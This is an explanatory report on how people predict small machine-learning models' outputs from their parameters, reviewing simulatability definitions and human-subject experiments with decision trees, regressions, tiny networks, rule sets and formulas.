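# How people predict a model's behaviour from its parameters, and how this is measured

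## Computing a model's output and having a sense of it

Simulatability is the degree to which a person can predict a machine-learning model's output, given some view of how the model works. That view may be all of the model's parameters, a list of rules, a graph or a short explanation of past outputs. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a model. The lawyer may want to redo the calculation to check the score, and may also want to argue about how much it would change if some fact about the client were slightly different.

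Redoing the calculation takes only arithmetic. The argument about small changes can also rest on arithmetic, but a lawyer who has handled many such scores might just know that one fact moves the score a lot and another hardly at all. These are separate abilities. Step-by-step simulation means working out the output for one input by carrying out the model's own operations, exactly or roughly. Intuition here means a remembered, approximate sense of which inputs matter, in what direction and how much, which a person uses to predict the output without carrying out those operations. The experiments in the following sections test one of these abilities or, often, a mixture of both, on models from decision trees to neural networks with a few hundred parameters.

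### Models small enough to read

A model takes numbers that describe a case (its inputs) and computes an output, which may be a number, such as a price, or a class, such as "edible". Its parameters, which are also numbers, determine the output for each input. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit a set of known examples, and then they stay fixed.

A linear model multiplies each input by its own parameter, then adds up the products and a constant. A parameter that multiplies an input or an internal value is called a weight, and papers on linear models also call it a coefficient or a factor. The model can use the sign of the total to choose between two classes. Logistic regression, a common linear model for classification, first converts the total into a probability. A total of zero becomes a probability of exactly one half, so the sign still determines the class.

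A decision tree computes its output through a series of yes-no questions. Each question compares an input with a threshold ("is blood pressure over 150?"), and the answer decides which question comes next. The last answer leads to a leaf, an endpoint that holds the output. The thresholds and the values at the leaves are the tree's parameters.

Additive models keep the sum of a linear model but drop the requirement that each input contribute in proportion to its size. In place of weight times input there is a function of that input, which can have any shape:

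$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the constant. Each function depends on only one input, so anyone can plot it. The plot is that input's response curve, which papers call a "shape function". *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) calls this family generalized additive models and traces it to Hastie and Tibshirani in 1987. It also plots a curve learned from intensive-care records. The horizontal axis is a measure of blood oxygenation, and the height of the curve is the contribution to the patient's risk of dying, which is high when oxygenation is poor and low when it is good.

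*InterpretML* (2019), which describes a software package for such models, treats each curve as a lookup table. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) works through one lookup, in which the curve's value at an input of 5 is -0.36. The reader adds this to the values for the other terms and the constant, then converts the total into a probability. The example model also has a term for two inputs jointly, which needs a two-dimensional map instead of a curve.

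### A worked example

Take a linear model with three inputs, each between 0 and 2:

$$\text{score} = 3a - 2b + 0.5c - 1$$

The class is positive if the score is above zero and negative if it is below.

| Input (a, b, c) | 3a | -2b | 0.5c | Constant | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.8, 2) | 3.6 | -1.6 | 1.0 | -1 | 2.0 | positive |
| (1, 1.2, 0.6) | 3.0 | -2.4 | 0.3 | -1 | -0.1 | negative |

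Someone who looks at the weights for a minute may come away with the rule of thumb that the output is positive when *a* is high, meaning 1 or more. This rule is right about (1.2, 0.8, 2) but wrong about (1, 1.2, 0.6). In the second case, the three products add up to 0.9, but the constant, which isn't multiplied by any input and is easy to forget, makes the score slightly negative.

If *a*, *b* and *c* vary evenly and independently over their range, the rule gives the model's class for about 82% of inputs. Roughly one input in six has a score within 0.5 of zero. The rule fails on 44% of these, which is not much better than tossing a coin, and on 13% of the rest. A slightly more complex rule, "positive if *a* is larger than *b*", gets both rows of the table right and agrees with the model on 89% of inputs. Like the first rule, it requires no multiplication.

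If we replace 3*a* with a hump, $f(a) = 3a(2-a)$, and leave the rest of the model alone, the contribution of *a* rises from 0 to 3 as *a* goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 at *a* = 2. At *a* = 1 nothing changes, so (1, 1.2, 0.6) keeps its score of -0.1. At (1.2, 0.8, 2) the score drops from 2.0 to 1.28. The input (1.8, 0.8, 2) scores 3.8 under the linear model and -0.52 under the hump, so the rule "*a* is high, so positive" now fails on inputs where *a* is highest. A reader can see this at a glance from a plot of the curve, but not from any single weight. The plot is less useful for finding the exact score, because a reader would see 2.88 only as "a bit under 3". That hardly matters for intuition, and "best in the middle" is easy to remember.

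### Stepping through the whole, and understanding the parts

Most later work starts from the definition of simulatability in Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human abilities are limited enough that disagreement about it can span only a few orders of magnitude. So no family of models is simulatable by default. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and a compact neural network may be easier to simulate than a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules.

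The definition of simulatability is ambiguous for decision trees. A full tree with ten levels of questions contains 1,023 questions, but a reader answers only ten of them to get the output for one input. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work a single prediction takes. A large tree can meet the second version without meeting the first, since a reader can compute any output on request and still have very little idea of what the tree does in general.

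Lipton's other notion, decomposability, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. A node in a tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model might represent the strength of association between an input and the outcome. Lipton warns against accepting such explanations uncritically. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or weak immunity. Someone who knows a lot about flu could therefore confidently predict the wrong sign for that weight.

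A model can be simulatable or decomposable without being both. The example above is easy to run by hand although *a*, *b* and *c* stand for nothing, while a linear model with 500 well-named inputs has readable parts but too many of them to work through. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, nonetheless treats every simulatable model as decomposable too. The *a*, *b*, *c* model would then not count as simulatable, which seems wrong because a schoolchild could compute it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's separation. It defines simulatability as inspecting the entire model and calculating its output, which is why it limits the depth of its decision trees. It defines decomposability as analysing inputs, weights or response curves one at a time.

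Simulatability and decomposability both differ from intuition. Simulatability in Lipton's sense means being able to do the calculation. Decomposability probably helps intuition, because "blood pressure raises the risk" is easier to remember than "*a* raises the score", but a person may understand every part and still misjudge how the parts add up. De Regt's criterion from the philosophy of science is closer to intuition. It counts a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations" (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, review of *Understanding Scientific Understanding*). De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, stress that which theories count as intelligible depends on context and can change over time. The same presumably holds for models, so a statistician and a first-time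 reader can gain different amounts of intuition from the same four numbers.

### How to tell which one a reader is using

Researchers cannot tell from a correct answer how the reader reached it. In the example, both calculation and a rule of thumb give the correct answer, "positive", for (1.2, 0.8, 2). The most accessible other evidence is response time. Calculating the example takes three multiplications and three additions or subtractions. A larger model takes more, so calculation slows down as models grow, while recalling a rule of thumb does not necessarily. Slack and colleagues use similar reasoning for readers who have already run a model once. If these readers answer a question about a slightly changed input much faster, they are probably not running the model again.

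Where the errors fall also helps distinguish intuition from calculation. Intuition tends to be least reliable near the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the score is zero. The rule of thumb above fails on 44% of the inputs close to the boundary and on 13% of the rest. A slip in exact arithmetic, such as a lost minus sign, can cause errors anywhere. But rough calculation also fails near the boundary, which limits this evidence. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had people think aloud while predicting a model's output. The strategies they identified for using displayed weights include "approximate calculation" and "feature attribution". Approximate calculation is still step-by-step simulation, only with rounded numbers, while feature attribution, or going by which inputs have the most influence, is much closer to intuition. The two could produce very similar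 mistakes on inputs near the boundary.

Another approach is to take the display away. The forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* bases a definition on this. It contrasts "decision simulatability", where a person can follow the procedure and arrive at the same output, with "theory simulatability", where the person studies the algorithm for a few hours, loses access to it and must then run it with a pen and a blank sheet of paper. The blank sheet is meant to rule out memorising a large set of weights, but a person could still memorise a very small model. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory. The example has four parameters and three inputs, seven items in all, so a determined reader could memorise the formula and keep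 calculating without the display.

Questions about many inputs at once help separate having a sense of a model from computing its output, because no single calculation answers them. For *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) asked 334 people both kinds of question in an online survey about mathematical formulas. One question asks which of four numbers is closest to the value of $(5x_1+1)/\cos(x_2-3.14)$ when $x_1 = 8$ and $x_2 = 6.28$ (the answer is -41). Another shows a different formula and asks whether it stays bounded, and whether it is defined everywhere, as its variable moves from -1 to 1. The paper presents these questions as examples of simulatability and decomposability, but the questions also illustrate the difference between computing one output and knowing how outputs behave over a range. The survey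 combines all the answers into one measure of interpretability, so readers cannot tell from a high value which of the two abilities a formula supports.

### Three tests that share two names

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three ways to evaluate interpretability: with real users doing real work, with people doing simplified tasks, and without people, using a formal property such as the number of non-zero weights as a proxy for human understanding. It proposes three formats for the simplified tasks. In a binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one, which measures preference and involves no prediction. In forward simulation, people get an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, they get an explanation, an input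 and an output, and must say what would have to change for the model to produce a different, desired output.

The name "counterfactual simulation" now covers two different tests. In Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), the experimenter edits the input and people predict what the model does with the edited version. The introduction describes this as Doshi-Velez and Kim's task, but a few pages later the paper says that Doshi-Velez and Kim ask users to do the editing, and that it has replaced their task with one that scales better. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition does include "and related variants", which gives the change some support. Usage remains divided. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) has people find the edit, as do Bin Rawshan and colleagues, while *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has them predict its result. This report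 uses "what-if prediction" for predicting the effect of a given change and "inverse task" for finding a change that has a given effect.

| Test | The reader gets | The reader gives | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | an input | the model's output | "forward simulation" (Doshi-Velez and Kim; Hase and Bansal); "simulatability" (Slack and colleagues) |
| What-if prediction | an input and a change to it, usually with the original output | the new output, or the size of the change | "counterfactual simulation" (Hase and Bansal); "counterfactual" (Lage and colleagues); "what if" local explainability (Slack and colleagues) |
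| Inverse task | an input, its output and a target output | a change to the input that produces the target | "counterfactual simulation" (Doshi-Velez and Kim; Bin Rawshan and colleagues) |

For the input (1, 1.2, 0.6), which has a score of -0.1, these tests require different calculations. In forward simulation, the reader must compute the whole sum. If a what-if question raises *c* from 0.6 to 1, the reader needs only one weight to see that the score goes up by 0.2, but also needs the old score to see that the class flips. In the inverse task, the reader must choose an input to change and divide the 0.1 shortfall by its weight. To flip the class, *a* must rise by just over 0.033, or *b* fall by just over 0.05, or *c* rise by just over 0.2. If the task asks for the smallest edit, *a* is the best choice. Someone with only the intuition that *a* matters most would choose it too, but would not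 know how far to move it.

### What the scores measure

When a model's outputs are classes, the basic score is the share of test inputs on which the reader's answer matches the model's, whether or not the model is right. A reader can score well without knowing anything about the model, because an accurate model and a well-informed person will both often give the right answer. Bin Rawshan and colleagues trained a small neural network to classify wines as high or low quality, and it was right on 85.0% of test wines. A person who knew each wine's true quality but nothing about the network would agree with it on 85% of them.

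The usual remedy is to pick test inputs so that the model is right on half and wrong on half, as Hase and Bansal do. A reader who always gives the true answer then scores 50%. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that to reach 70% on such a test, a reader has to reproduce at least 40% of the model's mistakes.

For numeric outputs, the score is the absolute deviation, the distance between the reader's guess of the model's output and the actual output. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) uses this score for a model that predicts the prices of flats, and separates it from two related quantities. Suppose a reader expects the model to predict 800,000 dollars and it predicts 600,000. The reader then estimates the price at 700,000, and the flat turns out to have sold for 750,000.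 The error in simulating the model is 200,000, and only this quantity measures how well the reader can predict the model. The 100,000 between the reader's own estimate and the model's measures how far the reader follows the model, though the paper confusingly calls this gap "deviation". The 50,000 between the reader's estimate and the sale price is ordinary prediction error.

Any score needs a chance baseline, the score a reader would get with no knowledge of the model. With two classes, the baseline is 50% only if the test is balanced. In the worked example, the model classifies 58% of evenly spread inputs as positive, so a reader who always answers "positive" scores 58%, and that is the baseline for the rule of thumb's 82%. In what-if questions, most small changes to an input don't change the class, so a reader can score well by always answering "no change". Slack and colleagues kept either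 strategy from scoring above 50% by choosing inputs so that half of the correct answers were "yes" and the class flipped in half of the pairs.

People bring their own expectations about wine or house prices, so they may beat chance without any help from the display. The display's contribution is therefore measured as a gain, which is accuracy with the display minus accuracy without it. Hase and Bansal first show people a set of inputs with the model's outputs and test them, then show the same examples again with explanations added and repeat the test. Part of a gain measured this way may be practice, because a second look at the examples could help by itself. Using separate groups of readers avoids this problem but requires more people. The test inputs also have to differ from the explained ones. Hase and Bansal point out that some explanations include the model's predicted probability, and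 a reader who sees it can score close to 100% by copying it.

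## Working through trees, regressions and tiny networks by hand

The most direct test of Lipton's definition is to give people a complete model and an input and have them compute the output. Slack and colleagues did this with 1,000 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. For each model, they first worked out the output for a given input (the forward question), then the output after a slight change to one input (the what-if question).

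The models had no subject matter, so participants could not use outside knowledge. Slack and colleagues drew 10,000 random points for each dataset, rounded the inputs to whole numbers and labelled each point "yes" or "no" by the sign of a single input. They then rotated the points in all but one of the four datasets, which spread the information across every input, so a model had to use them all. The problems were still simple enough for each kind of model to classify every test point correctly. Pilot participants took so long that the researchers cut the largest dataset from ten inputs to five.

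The neural network had one hidden layer of three nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. A final node combines the three results in the same way that a logistic regression combines its inputs. With five inputs, this network has 22 parameters, compared with six for the logistic regression.

### The worksheet and the scores

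Participants saw the tree as an ordinary flow chart. For the regression, they got a worksheet with one line per input. They multiplied each input by its weight, wrote the product in a box and added down the column. In the published example, the five inputs are -218, -220, 147, -9 and 34, and the constant is 0.02. Participants then turned the total into a probability by typing a formula into Google's search bar, and answered "yes" if it was at least 0.5. Anyone who knew that a total of 0 or more always meant "yes" could have skipped this step. For the network, participants filled in the same worksheet once per node, with one page per layer, and used the results from each page as the inputs on the next.

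Slack and colleagues analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and confirmed at the end, with their pay guaranteed either way, that they had really tried. Their counts of correct answers come to these percentages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Forward question | What-if question | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% (73–81) | 77% (73–82) | 64% |
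| Logistic regression | 64% (59–69) | 62% (57–67) | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% (55–65) | 54% (49–59) | 36% |

The intervals are wider than usual because they allow for the 28 statistical tests the researchers considered. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on either question and 25% on both together. People did clearly better with trees than with the other two models on every measure. On the forward question, the gap between the regression and the network could be due to chance, perhaps because the two worksheets were so similar. On the what-if question, the network's interval includes 50%, so Slack and colleagues conclude that trees and regressions are "locally interpretable" and neural networks are not.

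These scores are low for people who had every parameter in front of them and instructions for each step. If everyone either ran the model correctly or tossed a coin, 64% correct on the regression means that only about 27% of participants ran it correctly, compared with 54% for the tree and 20% for the network. Real errors don't divide this neatly, but a regression with at most five inputs is about as easy to simulate as a numerical model can be, and most people in this sample apparently couldn't simulate it reliably. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants never understood the regression and network tasks. They also stress that they tested each model with only one way of displaying it, so a better worksheet might have produced better scores.

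Slack and colleagues plot participants' times but don't give averages. Participants took noticeably longer on the network than on the other two models, in some cases more than 30 minutes. The researchers think participants kept going because they feared losing their payment, and that someone under ordinary time pressure would give up.

### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues also wanted a number that would predict how hard a model is to run by hand, so that other researchers could compare models without recruiting people. They proposed the runtime operation count, which is the number of arithmetic and true-or-false operations a program performs to turn one input into an output. They obtained it by tracing the program as it ran.

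The program performs three operations for each question in a tree: it fetches a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf and makes the comparison. It fetches and checks once more at the leaf. A path with *d* questions therefore takes 3*d* + 2 operations, which matches the two published examples (17 operations for five questions and 32 for ten).

A small tree for the inputs *a*, *b* and *c* from the earlier worked example first tests whether *b* is over 1.4. If it is, the output is negative. If not, the tree tests whether *a* is over 1, and the output is positive if it is and negative otherwise. The input (1.2, 0.8, 2) goes through both tests, which takes 8 operations. An input with *b* = 1.6 reaches a leaf after one test, which takes 5 operations.

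The linear model 3*a* - 2*b* + 0.5*c* - 1 takes six operations, whatever the input. Turning the total into a probability as on the worksheet adds four more (change the sign, raise to a power, add one, divide), and comparing the result with 0.5 brings the count to 11. A regression with *n* inputs takes 2*n* + 5 operations by this count. The five-input network takes 44, because each hidden node needs its own five products. A program also does bookkeeping that a person wouldn't, so a count traced from a program can be higher than a count by hand.

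Slack and colleagues preregistered the predictions that time would rise and accuracy would fall as the operation count increased. Time rose across all the tasks. Accuracy fell clearly only for trees, and the paper plots this fall without stating how much accuracy was lost per operation. The researchers found no clear trend for regressions or networks. They point out that these models covered a narrower range of counts, and that the regression and network ranges did not overlap, so nobody can tell whether networks were harder because they took more operations or because they were networks. Since participants consistently failed on the largest networks, Slack and colleagues tentatively suggest a limit of around 100 operations. The abstract presents the fall in accuracy as a general result, although the evidence for it comes from trees.

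The count treats all operations as equally hard, which is a weakness. A tree path with five questions takes 17 operations and a regression with five inputs takes 15 by hand, but checking whether 147 is over 90 is far easier than multiplying -218 by a decimal. *Human knowledge models* considers only models that people can evaluate in their heads in real time, with at most four yes-or-no variables joined by at most four logical operators. Linear regression doesn't qualify because it takes too many decimal multiplications.

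### A faster second answer

Participants answered the what-if questions much faster than the forward questions for every type of model. If Slack and colleagues are right about what a faster answer means, this suggests that participants relied more on intuition for the what-if questions.

The inference is weak because participants could still see the answers they had filled in for the original input. The first answer for a five-input regression takes five multiplications and five additions. When one input changes, four of the five products stay the same, so the participant needs only one new product and a new total. Someone who only did the arithmetic, with no idea which input mattered most, would also be much faster the second time.

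Arithmetic can explain the accuracy scores too. In the network, the changed input goes into all three hidden nodes, so a single change means three new products, three new sums and another pass through the last node. What-if questions should therefore be harder for the network than for the regression, and they were. We would expect the same result if people relied on intuition, since they presumably have less of a feel for a network. The response times are slightly better evidence for arithmetic. They rose with the operation count on the what-if questions as well, most clearly for trees, as we would expect if people were tracing a new path through the tree.

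The what-if scoring also gives no credit to a participant who starts from the wrong class but correctly judges that the change flips it, because their new class will be wrong. With two classes, a participant is right about whether the class changes exactly when both answers are right or both are wrong, so the published counts are enough to separate this judgement from the choice of starting class. For the network, 337 people were right twice and 212 were wrong twice, so 59% were right about whether the class changed, compared with 65% for the regression and 73% for the tree. The network figure is clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, although the same people's what-if answers were not. This suggests that "not locally interpretable" is too strong a verdict on the network, though it doesn't show insight, since a person who loses the same minus sign in both rounds may also be wrong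 twice.

The test is also difficult to do by intuition. In half of the pairs, a small change flipped the class, which can happen only near the decision boundary, where intuition is weakest. So the study can't show whether participants had intuition. What-if questions with the old worksheet hidden would have been more informative.

### Rules for feeding and treating aliens

Readers can apply logical rules without doing the multiplications. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied decision sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules. A typical rule recommends dairy or vegetables if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm. The reader finds the rule whose condition holds and reads off its output. The researchers wrote the rules by hand so that they could vary one kind of complexity at a time, but kept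 to the style of rules that a learning program would produce.

They made up two domains in which nobody has prior knowledge, food preferences of aliens and medicines for sick aliens. The second was meant to feel like a high-stakes decision. In each domain they ran three experiments:

| Experiment | What varied |
|---|---|
| Size | 2, 5 or 10 rules, with 2 or 5 terms in each output |
| New concepts | 1, 3 or 5 concepts, with or without a name of their own |
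| Repetition | each relevant input condition appears 2, 3, 4 or 5 times |

A "concept" here is a compound condition, such as "rainy and grumpy, or calm", that recurs in the rules. In one version, the rules repeat the condition in full each time, and in the other, they use a name defined on a separate line.

Participants answered three kinds of question. In simulation, they chose a recommendation that the rules allowed. In verification, they checked whether a recommendation fit the rules. In the what-if task, one fact about the alien changed, and they judged whether this made a correct recommendation wrong or a wrong one right.

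The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and kept only those who answered a full set of three practice questions correctly within two attempts. They also removed six people who spent more than five minutes on a question, which left 367. They asked participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and counted only correct answers towards the response times.

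Lage and colleagues give the extra seconds for each kind of complexity in a longer technical report:

| Change | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more output term | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Naming the concepts | +13.0 | +7.9 |
| One more repetition | +1.9 | +0.9 |

Going from two rules to ten added about eight or nine seconds, and going from one concept to five added about 24. The number of concepts and whether they were named had statistically significant effects in both domains, but repetition had no significant effect in either. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent on the effect of the rule set's size. The text reports a significant effect only for food, but in the tables the p-values are far smaller for medicine (0.00001 against 0.003 for the number of rules), and only those for medicine remain significant after correction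 for multiple tests.

Extra concepts slowed participants more than extra rules did, partly because of the experiments' design. In the concept experiment, participants had to work through every concept to reach the answer, so each extra concept added a step of reasoning. In the size experiment, they could scan an extra rule and dismiss it. The ranking was different in an earlier set of such experiments, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), where extra lines added the most time. Named concepts slowed people down in both sets.

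Lage and colleagues had expected names to help. They suggest that separate definitions make the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather deal with one long line than two short ones. They also propose testing whether the result holds when people know the concepts better or meet them more often. Familiarity matters for the difference between calculation and intuition. In the experiment, each name occurred only twice in a set of rules and the terms changed from question to question, so participants had to learn each concept but had almost no chance to use it. Someone who works with the same rules for a month might well prefer the names.

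None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The number of output terms came closest: in the medicine domain, each extra term lowered the odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers per wrong one) by about 13%, but this was not significant after the correction. The researchers think their instructions made the effects appear in response time instead, since careful people take longer on harder questions but still get them right. Participant selection probably contributed too. Slack and colleagues kept 93% of their sample and saw many errors, while Lage and colleagues removed 59% of theirs, mostly for failing the practice questions, and saw mainly differences in speed.

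The what-if task did lower accuracy. In the size experiments, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter of those for simulation, and answers took 14 to 21 seconds longer. In Slack and colleagues' study, by contrast, people answered what-if questions much faster than simulation questions. The amount of calculation required explains both results. Slack's participants had just run the model and had their work in front of them, whereas Lage's participants saw a new alien and had to check the recommendation both before and after the change. Two checks also leave more room for error. If a person gets each check right 90% of the time, independently, the comparison is right only 82% of the time.

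Lage and colleagues conclude that future studies could use the simulation task alone, since it gives the same ranking of the types of complexity as the other tasks and is cheaper to run. That is reasonable for finding out which rules people are slow to apply, but the task would be a poor way to find out whether people have a sense of what the rules do.

### A formula for how readable formulas are

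A small model can also be a mathematical formula, which some learning programs produce directly from data. Virgolin and colleagues generated 1,000 formulas from up to four variables, constants, the four arithmetic operations, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. Survey respondents answered four multiple-choice questions about outputs, some with graphs as the options, and four about behaviour over a range. They also rated their confidence in each answer.

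The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence and fitted a linear model to the result, which predicts the readability of a formula as a percentage:

$$79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_{na} - 4.5\,n_{c}$$

Here $\ell$ is the size of the formula (the number of variables, constants and operations), $n_o$ is the number of operations, $n_{na}$ is the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic, such as sines and roots, and $n_c$ is the number of times one of these appears directly inside another.

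The formula $(5x_1+1)/\cos(x_2-3.14)$ has two variables, three constants and five operations, one of which is a cosine. Its predicted readability is 79.1 - 2.0 - 2.5 - 3.4 = 71.2. The formula $5\sqrt{\sin(x-3.14)}$ is shorter, with seven components, but it has a sine directly inside a root, and its predicted readability is 64.4.

Length matters little under these weights. Another weight-times-input term in a sum adds four components, two of them operations, and lowers the score by 1.8 points. Putting a sine directly inside another sine lowers it by 8.6 points, nearly as much as adding five such terms. A plain count of operations would rank a single extra term as harder than the extra sine, because the term adds two operations and the sine adds one. The weighted ranking makes more sense, because most people can estimate a sum in their heads but would have to look up or reconstruct the sine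 of a sine.

The individual weights are uncertain, partly because Virgolin and colleagues fitted them to only 73 data points, after merging formulas with the same four counts and dropping groups with fewer than ten answers. The model explains about half of the variation in readability. Size and number of operations almost always rise together, so their separate effects are hard to estimate from this data. The respondents came from university departments, Twitter and a Reddit forum for casual mathematics, and are probably more comfortable with functions such as cosine than most people.

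Virgolin and colleagues then built the readability formula into a program that evolves formulas to fit data, and compared this with the usual practice of rewarding short formulas. On most of their 13 datasets, using the readability measure produced more accurate formulas at comparable points on the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. These formulas were often longer but had fewer sines and logarithms. The researchers inspected them and judged them easier or about as easy to interpret, but did not test this with readers.

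### Tedious to run, easy to grasp

Apart from Virgolin's questions about ranges, these studies measure whether participants can carry out a procedure they know, without mistakes, while the model is in view. The results are useful to someone like the defence lawyer who wants to check a score, but they are poor evidence of whether people's intuition about a model is good or bad.

A person can execute a model perfectly without learning what drives its output. In the small tree above, the input (1, 1.2, 0.6) goes through both questions, because *b* is not over 1.4 and *a* is not over 1, and the output is negative. The output is negative whenever *a* is 1 or less, whatever the value of *b*, so a reader who reports both answers as the reason includes one that made no difference. *No silver bullet* points out that, for interpretable models in general, explanations people find by inspecting the model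 can be correct and still contain any number of redundant conditions.

A long but regular model can be tedious to run and still easy to grasp. Experiments on computer code give this idea some support. In *On the Effect of Code Regularity on Comprehension*, Jbara and Feitelson (2014) had 39 students explain what short image-processing functions do. Each function came in a compact version and a longer, regular one that repeats the same structure for each neighbour of a pixel. The regular versions had more branches and were 46 and 53 lines long, against 26 and 34 for the compact ones, but the students understood them better. On a scale of 0 to 100, students averaged 81 on regular code and 48 on compact code when it was the first function they saw, and 64 and 54 when it was the second.

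A later eye-tracking experiment with 20 students suggests why. Feitelson (2023), in *From Code Complexity Metrics to Program Comprehension*, reports that the time readers spent on each repetition was about 40% less than on the one before. If understanding a block of code once takes effort *C*, then *k* repetitions take

$$C\,(1 + 0.6 + 0.6^2 + \dots + 0.6^{k-1})$$

Eight repetitions come to about 2.5*C*, whereas a simple count of operations would give 8*C*. Further repetitions add almost nothing to the total. A person who runs the code by hand still has to do the arithmetic all eight times.

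The parallel with trained models is only partial. A reader who understands the steps in one line of a regression worksheet understands them in every line, but each line has a different weight. How easy the model is to grasp therefore depends on the weights. A regression with 20 inputs, two with large weights and 18 with weights close to zero, takes 45 operations by hand, but a reader who remembers the two large weights can predict most of its outputs. There is no such shortcut when all 20 weights are of similar size and mixed sign, although the operation count is the same. The worksheet study and the decision-set experiments could not have detected this difference, because they never took the model away. Later experiments do, by testing whether people can recall trees from memory.

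## Estimating flat prices from displayed coefficients

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk, using linear models that predict the selling prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side. Every participant in the worksheet and rule experiments could see the model, but here about half could not and had to learn what it did from examples. Comparing the two groups shows what difference seeing the model makes. Because the models output a price rather than a yes-or-no answer, the researchers could also measure how far off each guess was.

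### One set of prices, four presentations

The researchers fitted a regression with two inputs to sales from 2013 to 2015 and rounded its coefficients:

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

They also fitted a model with eight inputs, but kept the constant and the coefficients for bathrooms and floor area the same. The model prices that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list for each flat are enough to work out the other six coefficients. The model adds $90,000 per bedroom, $100,000 per mile to the subway and $100,000 per mile to a school. It subtracts $25,000 per room, $200 per day on the market and $110 per dollar of the maintenance fee. For one of the test flats, the calculation goes like this:

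| Input | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 1 | +350,000 |
| Square feet | 925 | +925,000 |
| Constant | | -260,000 |
| *Price with two inputs* | | *1,015,000* |
| Bedrooms | 1 | +90,000 |
| Total rooms | 3 | -75,000 |
| Days on the market | 80 | -16,000 |
| Maintenance fee | 954 | -104,940 |
| Miles to the subway | 0.173 | +17,300 |
| Miles to a school | 0.312 | +31,200 |
| *Price with eight inputs* | | *957,560* |

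Participants saw model prices rounded to the nearest $100,000, so both models' prices for this flat appeared as $1.0 million. The researchers chose ten typical test flats for which the two rounded prices were the same. Every participant saw all eight facts about each flat, whether or not the model used them. The groups therefore differed only in how many inputs the model appeared to use and whether participants could see its coefficients.

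The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that had no model. It began with ten training flats. For each one, participants saw the model's estimate, estimated what the flat had sold for and then learned the actual sale price. This gave them feedback on their own estimates but no practice in guessing the model's.

The test phase had twelve new flats. For each one, participants guessed the model's price, saw it, and then estimated the sale price. They no longer learned what the flats had sold for. But because they saw the model's price after every guess, people without the coefficients kept getting new examples, and had seen 21 by the time they reached the last flat.

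### Two coefficients help, eight don't

The table gives the average simulation error, $|m - u_m|$, over the ten typical flats, where $m$ is the model's price and $u_m$ is the participant's guess at that price. The last two columns show how far participants' own estimates were from the model's price and from the sale price.

| Model shown | People | Simulation error | Own estimate vs model's price | Own estimate vs sale price |
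|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, coefficients visible | 248 | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two inputs, coefficients hidden | 247 | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, coefficients visible | 247 | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight inputs, coefficients hidden | 256 | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | 252 | – | – | $331,000 |

As the researchers had predicted, people who saw two coefficients were the best at guessing what price the model would give. Their average error was 36% lower than that of people who knew the model had two inputs but couldn't see the coefficients.

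On the published data for the flats, a person who always answered $1 million, roughly the average model price in training, would have a simulation error of $430,000. All four groups did much better, so people who saw no coefficients learned something from the examples or already knew something about flats. A person who knew every sale price but nothing about the model would have an error of about $165,000, and only the group with two visible coefficients had a lower error.

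Even this group was off by an average of $132,000. Someone who did the arithmetic correctly but forgot to round would be off by only about $27,000 on average, compared with $188,000 for someone who multiplied the floor area by 1,000 and ignored everything else. The group's average could come from some people calculating and others guessing, or from most people estimating roughly. The study didn't record how people arrived at their estimates.

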